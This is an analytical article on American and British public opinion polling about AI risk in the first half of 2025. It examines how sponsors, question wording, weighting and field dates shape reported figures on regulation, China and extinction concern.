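# Public opinion polling on AI risk, January to June 2025

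## The events, the pollsters and how to read their numbers

Opinion polls on AI risk measure how much people worry about artificial intelligence, which dangers concern them and what they want governments to do about them. In the first half of 2025, polling firms, research institutes and campaign groups polled Americans and, less often, Britons on these questions. Three events made the results politically important: a Chinese company released a cheap model that rivalled the best American ones, governments split over a joint declaration in Paris, and Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing their own AI laws. Journalists and campaigners then cited polls as the public's reaction to these events, although in several cases the respondents had answered before the event took place.

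### Three events

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model trained to reason through a problem before answering. DeepSeek (2025) said R1 performed on par with o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI, and released it free under a licence that allows commercial use. The markets did not react until 27 January, when the chipmaker Nvidia's share price fell 17%. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in US history, as Nusca reported in *DeepSeek* (2025). Few people who answered a survey on 21 January can have had R1 in mind, and many had still not heard of DeepSeek in February. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2502037* (2025), 40% of the 2,076 people surveyed that month were aware of ChatGPT only and 1% of DeepSeek only.

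The AI Action Summit met in Paris on 10 and 11 February. EU delegations had received its closing text, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 7 February. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs signed it, while the United States and the United Kingdom declined for very different reasons. DW (2025) reported that US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation".

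The third event was the moratorium, a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have banned enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. This was a case of preemption, in which federal law overrides or blocks state law. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 22 May. The clause mattered because 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, by a Stanford count that The Markup cites. The US Chamber of Commerce backed the moratorium because it wanted uniform rules, while 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Some senators tried to save the moratorium with a five-year version tied to $500 million in federal funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

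### Who asks, and who pays

The Pew Research Center and Gallup, two long-established American polling organisations, use probability panels, which are standing groups of respondents the pollster picks at random. Gallup (2025) finds its members by dialling random telephone numbers and sampling postal addresses, and nobody can volunteer. Pew also recruits its American Trends Panel by random sampling.

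YouGov, a commercial firm, runs an opt-in panel, which people join to take surveys. It selects among the members and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Other firms mix methods. Noble Predictive Insights, for example, polled registered voters on 15–18 April 2025 using both an opt-in panel and text messages to mobile phones, according to The Georgia Virtue's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025).

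Much of the polling on AI policy comes from organisations with policy goals of their own. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank, wants government to slow and regulate the development of the most powerful models, and sees polling as a way to achieve this. In its press release *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, AIPI says the field has no organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and offers to fill the gap. It also talks about using public feeling to "pressure lawmakers to take action". ControlAI, a campaign group, commissions YouGov to poll the British public. Its aims, set out in *2025 Poll Results* (2025), include licences for AI developers, monitoring of large computing clusters, and a ban on systems that could escape their environment, improve themselves recursively or become smarter than humans.

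Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington for safeguards on AI. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit best known for rating films and apps for families, wants laws, including state laws, that protect children from AI products. By contrast, TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, prefers one national framework to fifty different state ones.

A commissioned poll, meaning one that an organisation pays for, can rest on the same panel and the same weighting as a pollster's own work. The sponsor's influence comes in through the choice of questions and of the answers on offer. This matters most in forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick between stated alternatives, usually with a "not sure" option. In January 2025 AIPI (2025) gave its respondents three policies, two at a time:

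- A ban, for now, on building systems larger than existing ones beat no regulation of developers by 48% to 18%.
- Safety mandates, under which a government board must certify a model before release, beat the ban by 58% to 20%.
- Safety mandates beat no regulation by 73% to 7%.

So support for a ban was 48% or 20% among the same people, depending on what stood next to it. A campaigner could print either number without lying. (In the first pairing another 34% were not sure, which is a lot of people to leave out of a headline.)

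One-sided wording sometimes has a smaller effect. AIPI first asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI companies, giving only the reason in favour, and found 68% support and 9% opposition. When it asked again with arguments from both sides, support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. The shift was small, but the same people answered the two questions in succession, and some will have stuck to their first answer to be consistent.

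### What the margin of error covers

Every poll mentioned so far questioned a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error, as used here, is the most that this chance variation would move a result from the whole population's figure in 95 out of 100 samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or 0.98/√*n*.

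Take the survey that YouGov (2025) ran on 5–7 March, with 1,132 adult US citizens. The formula gives ±2.9 points, yet YouGov prints ±4. The difference comes from weighting. To make the sample match the population, YouGov counted some respondents for much more than others, with weights from 0.052 to 6.062, so that the heaviest respondent counted for as much as 117 of the lightest. When a result leans on fewer people, their individual quirks average out less well. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the sampling variance, and a common approximation takes it from the spread of the weights alone. YouGov's weights have a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.921, so:

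- design effect ≈ 1 + 0.921² = 1.85
- effective sample ≈ 1,132 / 1.85 = 612
- margin of error ≈ 0.98 / √612 = 0.0396, or about ±4 points

For sampling error, then, the 1,132 respondents are worth about 612 drawn purely at random.

The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate the design effect and effective sample size of polls that print only a sample size and a margin of error. Gallup reports ±2.6 points for 3,975 adults, which implies a design effect of about 2.8 and an effective sample of about 1,420. AIPI's January poll reports ±3.5 points for 1,228 people, which implies an effective sample of roughly 780. Gallup's effective sample is therefore less than twice the size of AIPI's, although it surveyed more than three times as many people.

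Results for subgroups have larger margins of error than results for the full sample. In the March survey, 62% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans described themselves as cautious about advances in AI. YouGov surveyed 390 Democrats and 311 Republicans. If the design effect is the same within each party, the margin of error on the gap between them is about ten points, so the nine-point gap could be due to chance. Chance can also explain differences between two full polls. If each has a margin of ±4 points, a change between them, such as a rise in worry about AI, has to exceed five or six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

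Bias is separate from sampling error and, in the literature on AI polling, easier to forget. The formula describes how much results would vary if YouGov sampled again from the same pool in the same way. It does not account for differences between people who join an opt-in panel and people who never would. YouGov weights by sex, age, race, education, past votes, party and voter registration, which corrects for panel members being too young or too educated, but not for differences outside that list. If people who answer online surveys in their spare time were more at ease with software than neighbours of the same age, schooling and politics, the poll would understate unease about AI. Surveying ten times as many of them would narrow the margin of error without correcting the figure. A probability panel reduces this problem but does not remove it, because many of the people a pollster picks at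 random decline to take part.

Earlier questions in a survey can also influence the answers to later ones, and margins of error do not account for this. YouGov's note on the March survey mentions 103 further questions that it did not report.

### When people answered

The field dates of a poll are the days on which respondents answered, which can be months before publication. Pew interviewed the public in August 2024 for a report published in April 2025. ControlAI's British poll came out on 6 February 2025 in Perrigo's (2025) TIME article, *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, four days before the Paris summit opened, so the answers cannot be a response to anything the British government did there. The poll by the opinion site Issues & Insights and the polling firm TIPP, reported by The Daily BS (2025), could more plausibly reflect a reaction to events, because its interviews began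 two days after Nvidia's fall.

| Poll | Field dates | Publication | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI/YouGov | 2–6 September 2023 | 19 September 2023 | 1,118 US voters | AIPI |
| Pew, public survey | August 2024 | April 2025 | US adults | Pew |
| Gallup | 26 November–4 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 3,975 US adults | with Telescope |
| AIPI | 19–21 January 2025 | January 2025 | 1,228 people in the US | AIPI |
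| ControlAI/YouGov | before 6 February 2025 | 6 February 2025 | British public | ControlAI |
| I&I/TIPP | 29–31 January 2025 | February 2025 | 1,478 US adults | Issues & Insights |
| ARI | February 2025 | March 2025 | 2,076 people in the US | ARI |
| YouGov | 5–7 March 2025 | March 2025 | 1,132 US adult citizens | YouGov |

A poll taken just after an event can measure the event's effect only if a pollster asked the same question in the same words beforehand, which is the purpose of a tracking question. I&I/TIPP's interviews show what Americans thought just after the crash, but on their own they can't show how the crash changed those views.

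PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* is the reason for the table's first row. It reports that 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, while 16% were against it and 21% were unsure. The article dates the survey to "last September", which anyone who came across it in early 2025 would naturally take to mean September 2024, a few months before R1.

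The poll dates from September 2023, a year earlier than that. Times News (2024) cited PC Gamer's report on 19 May 2024, so "last September" must mean September 2023. Vox, PC Gamer's source, had written about the poll by the time Mind Matters published *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023) that October. AIPI's press release confirms that YouGov questioned 1,118 voters on 2–6 September 2023. The release does not include the 63% figure, but its sample size matches PC Gamer's, as does the 67% who wanted to restrict the power of AI models. Another retelling, 80 Level's *Most of Surveyed Americans Do Not Want Super Intelligent AI*, gives the 63% alongside a result that does appear in the release, a 65% to 22% preference for keeping dangerous models from bad actors over giving everyone the benefits.

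Those answers therefore came sixteen months before the release of R1, so the 63% is not evidence of what Americans thought in 2025. The question's wording is also ambiguous. PC Gamer quotes it as asking whether regulation should aim at "delaying super intelligence", but reports the answer as support for preventing it, and a person can want delay without wanting prevention. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a much later poll that points in a similar direction, with over half of US voters opposed to companies building superintelligent AI. But voters can disapprove of what companies do without wanting a law against it, so the two figures do not make a trend.

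### Opinion before DeepSeek

The best starting point for American opinion just before these events is the survey that Gallup released with Telescope on 15 January 2025, five days before R1. Telescope backs products and people meant to make new technology benefit everyone. One of its projects is a tradable "offset" to help communities that technology has harmed, so it has an interest in how people see job losses from AI.

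Gallup asked who should deal with AI's possible harms. Of those surveyed, 96% said government should have a role in handling threats to national security, and 62% wanted government, rather than business, to take the lead. Most also held government at least partly responsible for reducing the spread of false information (88%), violations of personal privacy (82%) and the unauthorised use of people's likenesses (81%).

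These figures count everyone who held government "at least partly" responsible, including those who held business equally responsible. On privacy, 63% held the two equally responsible, which leaves only about a fifth of adults who looked mainly to government. The question did not mention any downside of government action, such as slower progress or losing a lead to China. 55% of respondents also said that they should take a lot of personal responsibility for using AI responsibly.

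The survey also shows how much answers depend on what people count as AI. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, yet 99% reported using at least one of six common products that contain AI. When YouGov asked in March about "AI tools" without listing any, 31% said they never used them.

Among young adults, 78% expected AI to harm job opportunities within five years, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over. Yet fewer people looked to government for help with job losses than with any other harm. While 68% gave government at least part of the responsibility for dealing with them, 52% held it and business equally responsible. Only about one adult in six therefore looked mainly to government for help with job losses, the problem that Telescope's offset is meant to address.

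## January to early May: DeepSeek, the Paris summit and the choice between speed and safety

Two polls from mid-January show what people wanted before DeepSeek made the news. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI on 16–17 January, and AIPI surveyed 1,228 Americans on 19–21 January. Both sponsors favoured stricter rules for AI, and both polls found a lot of support for them. But their questions were worded differently, which matters a great deal for the most drastic proposal in either poll, a ban on building more capable systems.

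### A ban, or something milder

In Britain 87% backed a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw developing "smarter-than-human" models, as Perrigo reported. ControlAI also lists 82% support for mandatory testing of advanced models by the UK's AI Safety Institute, 76% for monitoring large computing clusters, 75% for banning AI that could break out of its environment, 71% for licences and 63% for banning AI that could improve itself. The institute was already testing companies' models, but it had no power to require companies to make changes. Only 9% of respondents trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

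ControlAI's results page gives the level of support for each measure but not the questions. Respondents seem to have judged each proposal separately, so they could support all of them. Support was 87% for the safety law and 60% for the ban, so at least 47% of the sample must have backed both. The results don't show which of the two those respondents would have chosen if they could have only one.

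AIPI made its American respondents choose between policies, two at a time, and described them like this:

- Ban: building AI systems larger than existing ones would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved that such models would be safe.
- No regulation: developers would face no additional rules, and users alone would answer for illegal uses.
- Safety mandates: companies would have to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models. They could release a model only after a government board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks, including bioweapons and cyberattacks.

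When the alternative was no regulation, 48% of respondents chose the ban, but only 20% chose it when the alternative was safety mandates. At least 28% therefore chose the ban in the first pairing but not in the second, presumably because they wanted some control over developers and the first pairing offered no other kind.

The three descriptions were not equally appealing, though. Only the one for safety mandates mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks, and the no-regulation option put off anyone who thinks a developer should ever be held responsible for its product. AIPI offered no lighter rule, such as a duty to publish test results, so it is unclear whether the 73% who chose mandates over no regulation would also have preferred them to something modest. Republicans and Democrats answered almost alike, except that 25% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats chose the ban over mandates. Perhaps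 a government board appealed less to Republicans.

AIPI ran this poll for Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* said that the public would rather "halt AI development entirely" than let it go on unchecked. That goes well beyond the question, which covered only a temporary ban on systems larger than existing ones, and the 48% who preferred the ban to no regulation were not a majority. The article links to the full results but omits that respondents preferred safety mandates to a ban by nearly three to one. Perrigo later linked to the article when he wrote that the British findings mirrored recent American surveys.

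The British 60% is therefore better compared with AIPI's 48% than with its 20%, because the questions behind the 60% and the 48% offered no milder measure. Even that comparison is loose, because ControlAI asked about AI smarter than humans and AIPI about AI larger than existing systems. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 60% also thought, in October 2023, that public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging. The matching figures are weak evidence of stable opinion, because preventing something through policy is vaguer than outlawing it, and the two questions could easily have given different results on the same day.

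### China before and after the crash

A week before Nvidia's shares fell, AIPI also asked how the United States should keep its lead over China. Slowing China down with export controls and security requirements got 45%, while speeding America up with subsidies and limits on regulation got 25%. Republicans (45% to 27%) answered much like Democrats (47% to 22%). Lighter regulation was not popular even in a question about competing with China. But each option combined several policies, so someone who wanted both subsidies and strict rules had no suitable answer and may have been among the 30% who were not sure.

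AIPI gave respondents arguments for and against making it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries. It told them that supporters say China's progress relies on American technology and that terrorists could use American models to aid cyber and biological attacks. Opponents, it said, argue that export controls threaten innovation, favour large companies over small ones and are hard to enforce without harming open-source AI. Respondents favoured the ban by 63% to 15%. The two sides got about the same space, but the supporters' arguments were much more frightening because they included biological attacks.

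I&I/TIPP polled 1,478 people on 29–31 January, straight after the crash. Issues & Insights' *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025) reports that 60% were very or somewhat concerned about China "potentially surpassing the U.S." in AI, and 54% wanted the government to invest more to stay competitive. Republicans were more concerned (68%) than Democrats (58%) or independents (55%).

AIPI's 25% for subsidies and lighter regulation and TIPP's 54% for investment don't show that support doubled in the ten days between the polls, which spanned the DeepSeek crash, because the questions were different. TIPP asked about investment alone, while AIPI combined subsidies with lighter regulation and offered export controls as an alternative. Someone who chose export controls in AIPI's poll could have said yes to TIPP without changing their mind.

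ARI's poll is more informative about DeepSeek because it measured how many voters had heard of the company. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters for ARI on 13–15 February, more than two weeks after the crash. In the poll, 57% had never heard of DeepSeek, 26% had heard of it but did not know much, 10% were somewhat familiar with it and 7% were familiar. Only 19% had never heard of ChatGPT.

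The same voters were nonetheless worried about Chinese AI. ARI began its questions on China by stating that the country's "rapid advancements" had brought its latest models level with American ones. It then asked respondents whether this threatened national security (47%), threatened the economy and jobs (30%) or did not concern them (23%), with no "not sure" option. Two questions later, 46% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that China's advances could threaten national security.

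Of those polled, 74% were worried about China's progress in AI and 57% had never heard of DeepSeek, the company behind the most famous example of it. At least 31% must therefore have been worried without having heard of DeepSeek. Their concern can't have come from knowing about R1, so it must have come from what ARI had just told them or from what they already thought of China. A spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans by the research institute RAND supports the second explanation. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, among people of the same sex, age and education, those more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more worried about China leading. RAND concluded that the worry was mostly about China in general.

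The share who were "very concerned" was 28% in TIPP's poll and 46% in ARI's two weeks later, but the polls asked different questions, so the gap isn't evidence of growing alarm. TIPP asked about China getting ahead, while ARI asked about a threat to national security after telling people that China had caught up. More of ARI's respondents were optimistic about America's ability to compete in technology (47%) than were concerned about it (34%).

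ARI also found that 58% feared government would not go far enough in regulating chatbots, while 24% feared it would go too far. The order of the questions probably raised the first figure by making more regulation seem sensible. Just before this question, respondents had answered others about chatbots that form romantic or erotic relationships with users, about children under 16 using them, and about who is to blame when a chatbot encourages someone to harm themselves.

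### Did DeepSeek or Paris change opinion?

YouGov came closest to measuring a reaction to DeepSeek's release and the Paris summit, because it asked the same tracking questions before and after both events. It put them to 1,110 adult US citizens between 27 November and 3 December 2024 and repeated them in its survey of 5–7 March 2025, using the same panel and weighting method.

| Answer | Nov–Dec 2024 | March 2025 |
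|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on society | 34% | 40% |
| AI will have a positive effect on society | 35% | 30% |
| AI should be much more regulated | 34% | 41% |
| AI should be somewhat more regulated | 34% | 30% |
| I feel skeptical about advances in AI | 36% | 44% |
| I am concerned that AI could end the human race | 36% | 37% |

Both surveys have margins of error of about four points, so a change must again be nearly six points to be meaningful. The rise in skepticism is easily larger than that, the rise in support for much more regulation is also larger, and the rise in pessimism about society is only just larger. Public opinion probably soured a little over the winter, but mostly in intensity, since the share who wanted any increase in regulation only went from 68% to 71%. Fear of extinction, the most extreme risk in the survey, hardly changed.

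It is unclear whether DeepSeek or the Paris summit contributed to this shift. In the three months between the two surveys, Donald Trump also returned to office and announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. DeepSeek is an unlikely cause, since ARI found that most voters had never heard of it. It is still possible, because 43% had heard of it and a six-point shift requires only a few people in a hundred to change their answer. Some of the change was short-lived. When YouGov asked about AI's effect on society again on 23–25 April, 36% expected a positive one, about as many as in December.

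Pollsters asked even less about the Paris summit than about DeepSeek. ARI's interviews began two days after the summit closed, yet none of ARI's published questions mention it. New data on DeepSeek was also scarce. When the Pew Research Center wrote about the company in late January, it used a 2023 survey in which 66% of Americans rated China's technological achievements as above average or the best. None of these pollsters asked the same question shortly before and shortly after either event, so they did not measure the effect of either one.

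### Rules and the race

In each of three American polls from February to May, majorities supported both regulating AI and leading in it. When Vance warned against excessive regulation in Paris, he assumed that a country has to choose between the two.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Austin, Texas, that wants the United States to lead in AI and opposes heavy regulation by the states, paid for a poll of 1,170 likely voters on 6–10 February. In the Cicero Institute's *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025), 57% wanted more government regulation of AI, 15% wanted no change and 7% wanted less. Even among Republicans, 51% wanted more. At the same time, 73% thought it important for the United States to lead the world in AI. (The printed margin of error, ±2.87 points, is exactly what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 1,170 people. It therefore ignores the weighting,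 and the true margin is larger.)

When Cicero named an attractive use for AI, more voters wanted to make development easier for companies than harder. Half wanted it to be easier to develop AI that helps find cures for rare diseases, and 10% wanted it to be harder. For AI meant to cut the cost of groceries, utilities and gasoline, the figures were 45% and 9%. Voters were more divided on national security, at 34% and 17%. These answers are compatible with the 57%, since a voter can want strict rules for AI in general and quick progress on medicines, but a sponsor could choose to publish only one set of results.

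Cicero's own report on the poll, *Keeping America at the Forefront of AI Innovation* (Buhajla, 2025), says that 72% of voters are hopeful about AI. That figure combines the 9% who were excited and the 31% who were cautiously optimistic with the 32% who described themselves as nervous. A more natural count is 40% positive and 45% nervous or very afraid. The report also omits the finding that 57% wanted more regulation. It does include another 57%, which combines the 34% who thought companies should find it easier to develop AI for national security with the 23% who thought things should stay as they are. It says "virtually no one" opposes an independent council to advise on AI law, although 18% did. Its heading about voters rejecting a patchwork of state rules rests on a near tie, with 36% thinking the federal government better suited to regulate AI and 32% the states.

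In March, the polling firm Change Research asked voters to choose between regulating AI and promoting innovation. *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) reports that 62% wanted strict rules to make AI "safe and fair", even if this slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if this increased the risk. Most voters (65%) considered preserving America's lead over China a worthwhile goal, including 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. The write-up gives no sample size, so the margin of error is unknown, but no plausible margin would close the 42-point gap on regulation.

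The largest majority for safety over speed came from Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works to strengthen America's position in technological competition. Gallup interviewed US adults between 25 April and 5 May. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development at the cost of fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats (88%) and Republicans (79%) favoured keeping the rules. Yet 79% of all respondents also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

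Since each poll put both questions to the same people, the totals fix a minimum for the share who gave both answers.

| Poll | For rules | For a US lead | Both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero Institute, 6–10 February | 57% want more regulation | 73% call it important | 30% |
| Change Research, March | 62% want strict rules, even if innovation slows | 65% call it a worthwhile goal | 27% |
| Gallup–SCSP, 25 April–5 May | 80% want to maintain rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 79% call it important | 59% |

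So at least 59% of Americans wanted to keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly, and also wanted the country to have the most advanced AI in the world. These views are compatible. Respondents could call something important without giving anything up, and people can find two things important while caring more about one of them. Gallup mentioned a drawback in its question about rules, but that drawback was slower development, which is not the same as falling behind. Someone who thought the country was keeping pace with its rivals (34%) or moving ahead (12%) could suppose that it had time to spare. Others may have hoped that friendly countries would keep similar rules, since 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and only 14% wanted the United States to work alone.

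Support for American leadership is also weaker than the totals suggest. In Cicero's poll, 73% called it very or somewhat important, including 45% who called it very important. In RAND's survey, 72% rated its importance at six or more out of ten, but only 37% gave it a ten. In a later survey, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the country to be the AI leader. Pew published this more than a year afterwards, so opinion may have changed.

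The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because, as Vigers and Lall acknowledge, Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to maintain. The question joined AI safety to data security, so one respondent may have had government approval of new models in mind and another the protection of their bank details. The word "maintain" also implies that the rules already exist and that removing them would be reckless. Change Research asked about "strict rules" and mentioned competitiveness, and got 62%. These differences probably explain more of the 18-point gap between the two polls than any change of opinion between March and May.

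Gallup also asked about the kind of oversight people wanted. Nearly everyone (97%) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked who should write them, 54% named the government, 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and only 16% would let each company write its own. People had a clearer preference about who should test AI before release, with 72% choosing independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves.

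Another part of the same survey suggests how far the 80% might fall if the question mentioned a rival. Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons that use AI, and 39% were in favour and 48% against. When it asked about a situation in which other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against, according to Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*. Gallup attached no such condition to its question about safety rules, so it is unclear how many of the 80% would still accept slower development if it meant that China developed the technology first.

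## April to June: Pew's comparison of public and experts, and whether worry was rising

On 3 April 2025 the Pew Research Center published a comparison of ordinary Americans with people who work on AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rests on two surveys, one of 5,410 adults on 12–18 August 2024 and one of 1,013 experts between 14 August and 31 October 2024. Both surveys had therefore ended before the presidential election in November and well before DeepSeek released R1, so their figures can't reflect a reaction to either. (The report also quotes from 30 longer interviews with experts, which ran until 26 November, so some of those may have followed the election.)

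### Whom Pew counted as an expert

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew built one from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a large machine learning research conference, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. To take part, people on the list had to confirm that they lived in the United States and worked on or researched something related to AI. This definition covers engineers as well as people who study AI's business uses, social effects or ethics, according to Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public’s views of artificial intelligence*.

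Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of the 8,377 people on the list, and 12% of the list completed the survey. Of those who completed it, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. 40% were students, and 74% were men. The typical "expert" in this survey was therefore an academic, often a young one, rather than an employee of a company like OpenAI.

Pew could not weight the experts' answers, because no one knows what the whole group looks like, and it warns that they represent only those who responded. The printed margin of error of ±3.1 points is what the simple formula gives for 1,013 people picked at random. It does not allow for the possibility that the people who ignored the emails think differently. (The public survey has a similar weakness. Although 91% of the panel members invited took part, the response rate is 3% once Pew counts everyone who declined to join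 the panel or later dropped out. But there Pew can at least weight the answers to match the population.)

### Where the two groups differ

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 35% | 15% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
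| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| More worried that government regulation will not go far enough | 58% | 56% |

The shortage of women among the experts explains little of the gap in optimism between experts and the public. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If half the experts surveyed had been women, the overall share would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. Female experts were also more optimistic than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive effect.

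Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better, or because they have more to gain from it. Pew's questions can't separate the two explanations, but 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Experts at universities and those at private firms differed most on whether they trusted companies. Among university experts, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private firms. They were closer on AI's effect on the country, which 55% of university experts and 63% of private-sector experts expected to be positive, a gap barely larger than chance could produce.

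On regulation, 28% of experts and 21% of the public feared that the government would go too far. Another 16% of experts and 21% of the public were unsure, although *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) gives these two shares the wrong way round. Many people wanted more regulation from a government they did not expect to do it well, since 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. Republicans (70%) were more doubtful than Democrats (54%), but both groups answered while Joe Biden was still president, and the gap may not have lasted after the administration changed.

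Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) contains no question about human extinction or about people losing control of AI. In the closest items, Pew asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" and to "think on its own". Someone who expects major harm could be thinking of mass unemployment, fraud or an engineered pandemic. Pew also listed seven specific worries, including bias, impersonation and job loss, but none of them was a catastrophe.

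The public's 35% therefore doesn't measure how many Americans fear extinction. Among experts, a further 30% called major harm "somewhat likely", so half thought it at least somewhat likely, and the 20% figure is not evidence that experts dismiss the danger.

### YouGov's rising numbers

YouGov did ask about extinction, and it repeated its questions often enough to give some indication of whether worry grew during 2025. Its tracking question on AI's effects on society produced four results over seven months.

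| Field dates | Effects on society negative | Effects on society positive | Concerned that AI could end the human race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 40% | 30% | 37% |
| 23–25 April 2025 | 41% | 36% | no result |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 47% | 26% | 43% |

YouGov says that the negative share "steadily increased". It rose by six points, then one, then six. The difference between two of these surveys has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so neither six-point rise is convincing on its own, but chance is very unlikely to explain the total rise of 13 points.

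The April survey doesn't fit a steady decline in mood. The positive share rose by six points while the negative share hardly moved, because fewer people answered "neither" or "not sure". The order of the questions may have contributed to the change. YouGov asked this question first in April, but in March it came after one that asked respondents to choose from a list of feelings about AI, such as "scared", "skeptical" and "hopeful".

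The share expecting negative effects also rose among people who used AI tools at least weekly, from 17% in March to 27% in June. YouGov put the figure for everyone else at 50% in March, and the June totals imply about 56%. Weekly users were still much more positive than other people, and they grew from 28% to 32% of Americans, which by itself should have made the country a little more optimistic.

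### Did fear of extinction rise?

The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race rose from 37% in March to 43% in June. Both surveys had effective samples of about 600, so the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63/600 + 0.43 × 0.57/600) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points

The six-point rise, from 37% to 43%, just exceeds that. But YouGov rounds its percentages, and if the exact figures were 37.4% and 42.6%, the rise would be 5.2 points and would not exceed it. Most of the increase was also among the "somewhat concerned", who went from 23% to 27%, while the "very concerned" went from 14% to 16%.

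Picking out changes after seeing the results is also a problem. YouGov repeated many questions in June, and even if opinion had stayed the same, about one in twenty would show a change larger than its margin of error. The write-up reports that more people were very concerned about deepfakes (58% to 63%), dependence on technology (45% to 50%), the loss of creativity and drive (44% to 49%) and less face-to-face contact (41% to 46%). Each increase is five points, slightly too small to distinguish from chance.

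Many answers moved in the same direction between March and June, but these changes are not separate pieces of evidence that worry was rising, because the same 1,112 people gave all the June answers. If YouGov happened to draw a gloomier group in June than in March, the answers to nearly every question would have shifted together.

One result counts against that explanation. In June, 31% of workers expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry, down from 48% in August 2024 and 40% in April 2025. The share worried about losing their own job or hours was 35%, the same as in July 2023. A sample that was more pessimistic by chance would probably have been more pessimistic about jobs too. So people seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society but less pessimistic about its effect on their own line of work.

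Concern about extinction probably rose slightly. This was not a new high, since YouGov had found 46% concerned in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. People also remained less intensely worried about extinction than about the other dangers on YouGov's list. In March, 14% were very concerned about extinction, compared with 33% for worse mental health, the lowest figure among the 15 other dangers.

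A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may well be concerned about it, as may someone who thinks it more likely than not. YouGov did not ask for a probability, so the 43% who were concerned can't be read as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone.

### Why Pew found no increase

Pew surveyed 5,023 adults on 9–15 June 2025, about two weeks before YouGov's June survey. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% in August 2024.

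| Pew's field dates | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, as ChatGPT became famous. Pew's surveys are also large enough to detect a smaller rise than the one YouGov found. The August 2024 survey has a margin of error of ±1.6 points, and if the June survey's is similar, any change of more than about 2.3 points between the two would have been statistically significant.

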